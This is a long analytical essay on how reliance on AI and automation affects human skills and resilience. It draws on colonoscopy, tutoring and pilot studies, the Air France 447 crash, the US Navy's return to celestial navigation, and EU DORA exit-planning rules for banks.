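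Computer science enrolment has also recovered from a larger drop. The number of new majors at American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash, and later rose far above its old peak. It recovered because employers wanted programmers again. If AI keeps demand for beginners low, a shortage of experts may not bring students back, because a first-year student in 2026 won't become an expert until the mid-2030s.

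### Is code the new assembly language?

Programmers have given up important skills before, mostly without regret. In the early 1950s they often wrote in assembly language, which specifies each instruction for the processor. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, gradually took over that job. Later, languages such as Java spared many programmers from having to reserve memory for data and release it afterwards. Most programmers today would struggle to write a large program in assembly, and hardly anyone thinks they should practise. Writing ordinary code may become another skill that programmers give up without much regret.

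This is a good reply when people can trust the tool without checking its work. A compiler follows precise rules, and programmers very rarely need to read the instructions it produces. An AI model can write two different programs for the same request, and a request in English usually leaves many details open. Somebody has to check that the program does what its users need, and the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found suggest that this still takes a lot of human work. If AI becomes reliable enough to do the checking too, reading code may matter as little to most programmers as reading assembly does now.

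The reply also depends on how many experts society needs. A few specialists still write compilers and work in assembly, and that is enough because one repair to a compiler helps everyone who uses it. A company's billing software, by contrast, may be unlike anyone else's. If AI became unavailable, thousands of companies would simultaneously need people who could understand their code.

Compilers are also hard to take away. Many are free, and a company can keep running its copy whatever happens to the supplier. The same is true of an open-weight model, but not of an online service like the one Italian developers lost in 2023.

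Even an old programming skill can be missed when too few people have it. In April 2020, as pandemic unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's computers, Governor Phil Murphy appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a language dating from 1959. The historian Mar Hicks has since argued that COBOL got too much of the blame and that the newer website where people filed claims was the weak point. Still, the state was running a vital service on code that too few of its staff could read.

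## Endoscopists and students tested without AI

A study of doctors in Poland offers a better before-and-after comparison of unaided work than METR's data on programmers. The doctors perform colonoscopies, examining the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. After their clinics started using AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths less often when working without it than they had before.

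### The Polish colonoscopy study

The growths are called adenomas. Few of them turn into cancer, but most bowel cancers begin as adenomas, so doctors remove any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. A missed adenoma matters because a patient with a clear result may not have another colonoscopy for ten years.

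The AI analyses the video during the examination and marks anything that looks like a growth. In 20 randomised trials taken together, it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system.

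The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The detection rate fell at all four centres.

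### Did AI cause the fall?

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes that winter could also explain the result. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimate.

Workload is harder to adjust for. The centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, since the count excludes the screening work they had stopped. But patients who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those seen promptly, even after adjustment for age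 and sex.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had managed before they had any AI, which also suggests that something else had changed. If the later patients had fewer adenomas and the doctors were as skilled as ever, detection would fall on both kinds of day, but by less on AI days because the system would catch some growths the doctors missed. The figures fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with a loss of skill on both kinds of day, the explanation Budzyń and colleagues prefer. They add that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, the randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whose skills had already declined.

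Chance may also have enlarged the drop, because groups that start unusually high tend to fall back towards the average whatever happens to them. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, while the two with the lowest rates fell much less. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

The harm to patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per hundred colonoscopies, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), it is unclear whether finding more very small growths with AI reduces deaths from bowel cancer.

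Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. It seems more likely that they searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was on. A lapse in attention could harm a patient as much as a loss of knowledge, but it might be much quicker to correct.

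### Replies and newer studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter, called the change "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may pay less attention to spotting them and more to inspecting the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That would be a reasonable trade, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees might never learn to search systematically. They also noted that the Polish detection rate left out serrated lesions, which are flatter growths that are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

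Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

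| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test their doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so they can't show that it ever got worse. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it. Their sample was also too small to rule out a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

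Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI arrived and the doctors who were best at detection improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors may improve through practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

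### A year with cancer specialists

Researchers in the Polish and Norwegian studies measured results but didn't ask doctors what had changed in how they worked. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 people at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The group included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to direct radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue.

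Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But a dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He now sensed less often, at first glance, that a plan for a difficult case was wrong. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

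These are mostly the participants' own impressions, collected by researchers who were asking them about skill loss. In the only test, an informal exercise, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI. They took longer than they used to, but Ehsan and colleagues report no times from before or after. The study is better evidence of how reliance can grow without managers noticing, since speed and plan quality looked good throughout.

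Some staff kept up their skills on their own initiative. One made a plan without the AI at least once a week, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output to win a free coffee. When a physicist argued for regular practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

### Students who lost GPT-4

The best-designed experiment on losing AI took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam with very similar problems and no help.

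The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints and had instructions not to reveal the full answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
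| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, where the difference was about five points out of a hundred. Those with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. The hints prevented the harm, but the better practice results brought no measurable extra learning. The GPT Base group didn't realise they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better in the exam than they would have otherwise.

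GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so its mistakes might have confused students. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems it usually got right with those it often got wrong. Faulty reasoning from the chatbot lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much, though students should have found them easier to catch. This is probably because many students copied the answers without working through them; the most common message students sent the chatbot was "What is the answer?"

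Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random and both used the same model, the difference in exam scores came from the chatbots' design. GPT Tutor withheld answers, and it also had correct solutions and lists of common mistakes that teachers had written for each problem. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two features, although the evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. Current models solve school maths far more reliably than GPT-4 did, so a tutor built today would need the teachers' solutions less, but an ordinary chatbot would also give students more reliable answers to copy.

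Unrestricted AI use doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use any AI tool scored 7.2 points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

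The two results are compatible if learning depends on the work students still do themselves. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and they spent a little more time reading and a little less writing. Gains faded among those who had AI write for them, though they were only 9% of users, probably fewer than ten people. Copying a maths answer skips the step the exam tests, whereas an explanation of gene editing contains the facts a student needs to remember. A tool that withholds answers makes the better way of working the default.

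Other recent results are also mixed. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from teacher-designed tools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses records from the maths platform ALEKS, links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

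The Polish doctors may have lost some of their skill, while the Turkish students failed to acquire one. Regaining a skill is usually easier than learning it for the first time. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even ones he thought he had forgotten. An experienced doctor also knows what good work looks like and can often practise alone. Someone who never learned needs a teacher, suitable cases and much more time. Learning one missed maths topic might take an afternoon, but training a doctor could take years, and the hospital would need senior staff who could still teach the unaided method.

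It is also harder to detect that someone never acquired a skill than that they lost one. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI and 36.3% after losing it, but they had also gained well over a year of experience. If they would have reached 40% by practising without AI, then AI slowed their learning, and a before-and-after comparison would not reveal it. Detecting this requires comparing them with similar trainees who never used AI.

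Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. They studied only six doctors and didn't assign them at random. Contractor and Reyes cite a less encouraging result from patent law, where using an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones.

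*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how such a gap could become permanent. In some versions of the model, experienced workers reach their full potential while beginners rely on AI so heavily that their skill falls to zero. The model assumes that skill is proportional to practice, so someone who does half their work with AI ends up with half their potential skill. Real skills may be less fragile, since many people who use a calculator for nearly all their arithmetic can still add.

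### Recovery after AI is removed

Almost nobody has measured recovery. In Poland the AI stayed in use, so the study couldn't show whether the doctors' detection would have recovered without it. The Norwegian trial removed the AI but didn't establish a loss to recover from. The cancer specialists kept their planning system throughout.

In education, Bastani and colleagues tested students in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the GPT Base students caught up later. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before testing. Caosun and Aral cite a study in which students who had learned with ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who had learned without it, but the study measured retention, not how quickly students could relearn the material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which describes a trial in British classrooms, says researchers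 still need to follow students over several months.

Claims that the damage is nearly irreversible therefore come from models. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) fit rates of skill loss to the Polish and Turkish results, among others, and predict that people who have lost almost all of a skill will barely recover it even if AI disappears. As support, they say that students who had the hint-giving tutor "recovered fully", but those students had never fallen behind, and the experiment didn't test recovery.

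A better study would take AI away from long-term users for several months, test their unaided work every week, and compare them with a group that kept using it. It would also record how much retraining each person needed. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for a period with AI and a period without it.

Both letters about the Polish study recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, much as aviation regulators recommend manual flying for pilots. The physicists and doctors who still plan some treatments by hand believe this preserves their skills, but Ehsan and colleagues didn't test whether they had kept more skill than colleagues who don't.

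## Pilots: manual skill kept up by rule

Airlines have had much longer than hospitals to learn how automation affects skill. Airliners had autopilots by the 1930s, and since the early 1980s many have also had computers that can steer them along a whole planned route. Pilots now usually fly by hand only around take-off and landing, but they must be ready to take over at any moment, and regulators require them to prove regularly that they can.

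### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why it is hard to take over from a machine. She argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when something goes wrong. An operator who spends every shift watching gets no practice at the controls, and so is poorly prepared to step in. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft.

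A skilled operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may start overshooting again too. The operator then can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the plant's problems. The plant is also likely to be in an unusual state, so an operator who is out of practice has to do a harder job than usual.

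Operators also need to know the current state of the process. When people ran plants by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called on in an emergency doesn't have that time. Watching the displays is a poor substitute, because even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

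Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators rarely get to practise on real problems. She suggested giving operators a short spell of manual control in every shift or, if that was impractical, time on a simulator. She also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the skills that those of 1983 had mostly learned by running plants manually.

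### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Three decades later, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how much airline pilots could still do unaided. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a simulator at a NASA research centre. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

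| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Following the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Holding the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Tuning a radio navigation beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognising the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
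| Working out that a heading indicator was faulty | 7 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off, yet the group did not fly significantly worse without them during the arrival phase.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. They remembered how to work the older radio equipment, but many failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error, and none of them practised this kind of navigation in their normal flying.

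Instrument faults caused similar trouble. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude.

About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the automation fully on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their mental skills. That would fit Bainbridge's argument, but pilots who daydream more may simply be worse navigators, and 16 volunteers are too few to tell.

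The study found weaknesses, but nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of ability, which assumes that nearly every pilot would have passed before using automation.

An older experiment, published in 1971 and recounted by Casner and colleagues, does have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. The pattern was the same even though these pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch the automation work.

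Hand-flying skills can fade too. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported a simulator test of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how precisely they flew than total experience. Long-haul pilots get less practice because they make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft was otherwise working, and its speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. But one of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The crew had to lower the nose and keep it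 down to recover, but they never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Their few simulator exercises on stalls had taken place at low altitude, and they had known the stall warning was coming. They could not have learned manual flying at high altitude on the job either, because the autopilot normally does all the flying there. The crash is therefore better evidence that automation can prevent people from learning a skill than that it makes them forget one.

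Poor skill was not the only cause of the crash. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, so the correct response, lowering the nose, could set it off again. The investigators also blamed confusing displays, the shock of the autopilot's sudden disconnection and poor coordination between the pilots.

Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots a similar failure by blocking the simulated speed sensors. Fifteen flew on until the stall warning went off, but 14 lowered the nose in response, and all but one worked out what was wrong. Even so, half the pilots set off the warning four times or more.

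The legal case has lasted far longer than the flight investigation. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026)). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. The appeals court listed inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been dealt with sooner, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. Airbus said it would appeal, so the conviction may not stand (France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026)).

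### What pilots must practise, and what it costs

Regulators require pilots to practise in simulators but mostly only advise them to practise on ordinary flights. Under the traditional American rules, captains return to the simulator for a check or training every six months and first officers every year. Airlines can instead follow the programme described in *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), a document from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The programme replaces set hours of training with proficiency tests based on a detailed analysis of the job's tasks.

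The list of manual exercises grew after Air France 447 and a crash near Buffalo, New York, earlier in 2009. In the Buffalo crash, the captain also pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning. Since March 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme angles, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings.

The FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, at times for the whole departure or arrival and potentially for the entire flight. It recommends that captains decide when manual flying is sensible, taking account of weather, traffic and how tired the crew is. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless an airline has sound scientific evidence for the number.

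Simulator practice is expensive, but much cheaper than practice in an airliner. A simulator that reproduces the cockpit and its motion costs more than $10 million to buy, or several hundred dollars an hour to rent. If an airline's 5,000 pilots train in pairs, with two four-hour sessions each per year, they need 20,000 simulator hours, which cost $10 million at $500 an hour. The pilots also lose 10,000 working days. If each day costs $1,500, the total is $25 million a year, or $5,000 a pilot. Manual flying on a scheduled flight costs almost nothing extra, but it adds to the crew's workload and leaves them less attention for other problems.

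Airlines that discourage manual flying take a different risk. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and slow at San Francisco on a clear day and hit a seawall, killing three people. The airport's electronic guide to the descent path was out of service, and the pilots had not realised that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling their speed. American investigators recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often.

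### Does the practice work?

Simulator checks ensure that pilots can do the exercises tested, but pilots often know which exercises to expect. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies such as a stall, sometimes as practised in training and sometimes by surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions smoothly and the surprise ones much less consistently. In the 2014 study, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The FAA tells airlines that well-rehearsed exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill. It suggests less predictable ones, such as flying the last 20 miles to the runway by eye with no help from automation or air traffic control.

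Varied practice seems to prepare pilots better for surprises. Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported in 2018 that pilots who trained on unpredictable scenarios later coped better with a surprise than those who trained on predictable ones. The experiment had only 20 participants.

Much less is known about manual flying on scheduled flights. In January 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing their manual skills. In 2022, the FAA advised airlines to use flight data and pilot surveys to review their policies, but it set no minimum amount of manual flying that an inspector could check.

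Flying has become much safer as automation has spread, so automation has probably prevented many more crashes than the loss of manual skill has caused. The crashes that still happen are too few and too varied to show whether one airline's policy on manual flying works better than another's.

### Back to the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, a manual skill, and later decided it needed it again. For centuries, sailors had found their position by measuring the angle between the horizon and the sun or stars with a sextant, then working through pages of arithmetic. A good navigator could get within a mile or two. The satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS), fully operational from 1995, was accurate to a few metres and took no effort. In 1998 the Naval Academy dropped its celestial navigation course, one of its harder subjects, to make room for more training in electronic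 methods. By 2006 the wider Navy had stopped teaching it too.

The US Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation because its ships had come to depend on a single system, GPS, that an enemy could attack. GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam, and an attacker can also broadcast false ones. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, after a gap of about five years, and the Naval Academy brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year, after a gap of about 17. The Academy taught it for about three hours instead of as a full course.

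Restarting was fairly easy because other people had kept up the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, since its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing examination. Government astronomers were still publishing the navigation tables. The Navy also had older officers who had learned the method before 1998, though fewer of them would have remained with each year it waited.

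### Could offices do the same?

The Coast Guard's examination kept celestial navigation from being dropped for the reasons the Navy dropped it, and pilot licensing does the same for manual flying. An airline can't save money by skipping simulator checks, and it doesn't lose business by complying, because its rivals have to pay for them too. The hospital administrator who thought it would be impossible to win support for practice time had no such rule to cite. Most office workers don't need a licence. Lawyers and accountants often do, but their professional bodies usually ask them for hours of further education and rarely test whether they can still do the work unaided.

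Office workers can practise more easily than pilots because they don't need a simulator. An analyst can redo a finished case with the AI switched off and compare the two results, which takes only the analyst's time. Practice is harder to arrange for work that takes months or depends on dealing with clients, but it would suit a good deal of writing, programming and checking.

Deciding what to practise would be much harder for office workers who use AI than for pilots. A regulator can list what a pilot must do by hand and measure the result in feet and knots, and the manual controls are still in the cockpit. There is no comparable list for a marketing manager, and two competent people may disagree about whether a report is any good. AI also changes the job. A company that uses AI to read every customer complaint may have read only a sample before, so its staff would have no earlier way of reading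 them all to go back to.

When an autopilot fails, pilots also need their manual skills only until they land. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where most airliners cruise, aircraft may pass 1,000 feet above or below one another, and the rules require equipment that holds altitude automatically. If every autopilot failed, crews could land the aircraft already in the air, but airlines could not run their normal schedules. Manual practice prepares pilots for a temporary failure, whereas an office that gave up AI for good would have to do its work without it every day.

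## Banks and the legal duty to plan an exit

Unlike most offices, banks in the European Union must have a plan for leaving an important technology supplier, even if that supplier is working well. The requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. DORA also covers insurers, investment firms and stock exchanges, among others.

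Earlier EU rules often dealt with technology failures by making banks hold capital against the losses. Capital can cover those losses after a payment system fails, but it doesn't ensure that people's wages are sent. DORA instead treats dependence on a supplier as a risk to manage before anything goes wrong. The Pentagon, by contrast, worked out how to replace Claude only after President Trump had ordered its removal.

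### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to technology that supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, interrupt its services or put it in breach of financial law. Running customers' accounts clearly qualifies. These duties wouldn't cover a chatbot that helps staff look up the holiday policy. Each firm initially decides for itself which functions qualify, so a bank that describes a model as a minor aid to staff can avoid planning for its loss unless a supervisor disagrees.

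A bank needs an exit strategy for every service that supports such a function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking rules or worsening its service to customers. The strategy must identify alternatives and explain how the bank would recover its data and move the work to another supplier or in-house. The bank must write the strategy down, test it "sufficiently" and review it periodically. It also needs contingency measures to keep the business going in the meantime.

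The contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service for an adequate transition period. This helps a bank in a dispute over price or quality, but it would have been little help on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of a government order.

### Supervising the suppliers

A bank is responsible for its own technology risks however large the supplier is, but a single bank can do little to investigate Amazon or Microsoft. The EU's three financial authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, can therefore designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities start from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep. They then consider how much the supplier's failure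 would harm the financial system as a whole, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.

In November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities designated the first 19 critical ICT suppliers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. One of the authorities leads oversight of each supplier and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

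The lead authority can penalize a supplier for withholding information, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If a supplier rejects one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service, temporarily or permanently. The threat is credible only if the banks could manage without the supplier, so this part of the regime depends on their exit plans.

Banks can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited. An EU subsidiary can give inspectors access, but it can't overrule an order from the US government.

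### How the duties reach AI

DORA became law two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its rules cover digital services in general, so they apply to an AI model that a bank uses over the internet as well as to its payroll system.

The 19 designated suppliers do not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. The Act lets any supplier apply for designation, and an AI developer might apply because supervision would reassure banks.

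A bank can also depend on an AI developer without a contract with it. Its loan software may come from one company, which uses a second company's model through a third company's cloud. The Act requires banks to consider the risks of such chains, and the authorities count indirect reliance when they designate suppliers. But a bank first has to know the model is there, and software companies can add AI features in routine updates. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes large banks that read suppliers' release notes to catch AI features they haven't approved.

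Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to plan both for an orderly exit from an important supplier and for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier suddenly fails. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could threaten the whole financial system if firms couldn't quickly move to others. The Treasury can designate suppliers as critical, but in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that it had not designated any. That month, British and EU authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

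All these rules deal mainly with changing suppliers. DORA lets a bank plan to move to another supplier or to do the work in-house, which could mean running a different model on its own computers. The FSB's non-binding guidance says exit strategies for the riskiest uses of AI "may include" another AI supplier or the ability to continue manually. A bank can follow either text without showing that it could work without AI.

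### A bank that screens loans with AI

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications every working day. An external model reads the payslips and bank statements and estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. The model decides 800 applications and passes the other 200 to staff. Each review takes half an hour and each reviewer has about five hours a day for reviews, so the bank needs 20 reviewers. The bank has classed lending as an important function, so it must show how it would cope without the model's supplier.

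Moving to another company's model is fairly easy to plan. The bank signs a contract with a second supplier and runs 10,000 old applications through both models overnight. The scores won't match exactly. If 2% of the borrowers approved using the first model later defaulted, the bank adjusts the second model's cut-off until it would approve a group with about the same default rate. The bank knows only how the people it lent to repaid, so it can't check the second model's scores for applicants it turned down. The bank can then send 50 live applications a day to the second model and, one weekend, switch all applications over. Each step produces figures that a supervisor can inspect, and the bank can repeat the test whenever either model changes.

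Moving to human staff is much harder to plan. Reviewing all 1,000 applications by hand would take 500 hours a day and require 100 reviewers, and the bank has 20. It would fall behind by 800 applications a day, and after two weeks 8,000 applicants would be waiting. Keeping another 80 reviewers on standby at €60,000 each would cost €4.8 million a year. The bank could instead list 80 employees in other departments who used to assess loans, but the list would become less useful every year as people left or forgot how to do the work.

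The staff plan is also hard to test. Ten reviewers could spend a day on old applications with the model's scores hidden. That would show how fast they work and how well they spot bad loans, but not whether other departments could spare 80 people for several months. To find that out, the bank would have to switch the model off and make real customers wait. A plan that involves long waits arguably also fails DORA's requirement that leaving a supplier not harm the service, so the bank has a legal reason to prefer a second model.

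EU data protection law helps a little. It generally entitles people to ask for a human review of an important decision that a machine made alone, so the bank needs some staff who can judge an application. If each of its 20 reviewers also spent one day a month assessing ordinary applications without the model, that would take 240 working days a year, or about one full-time job. This practice would maintain their skill, but it wouldn't supply the missing 80 people. Regulators require pilots to practise in a similar way in simulators, but DORA has no equivalent for loan reviewers.

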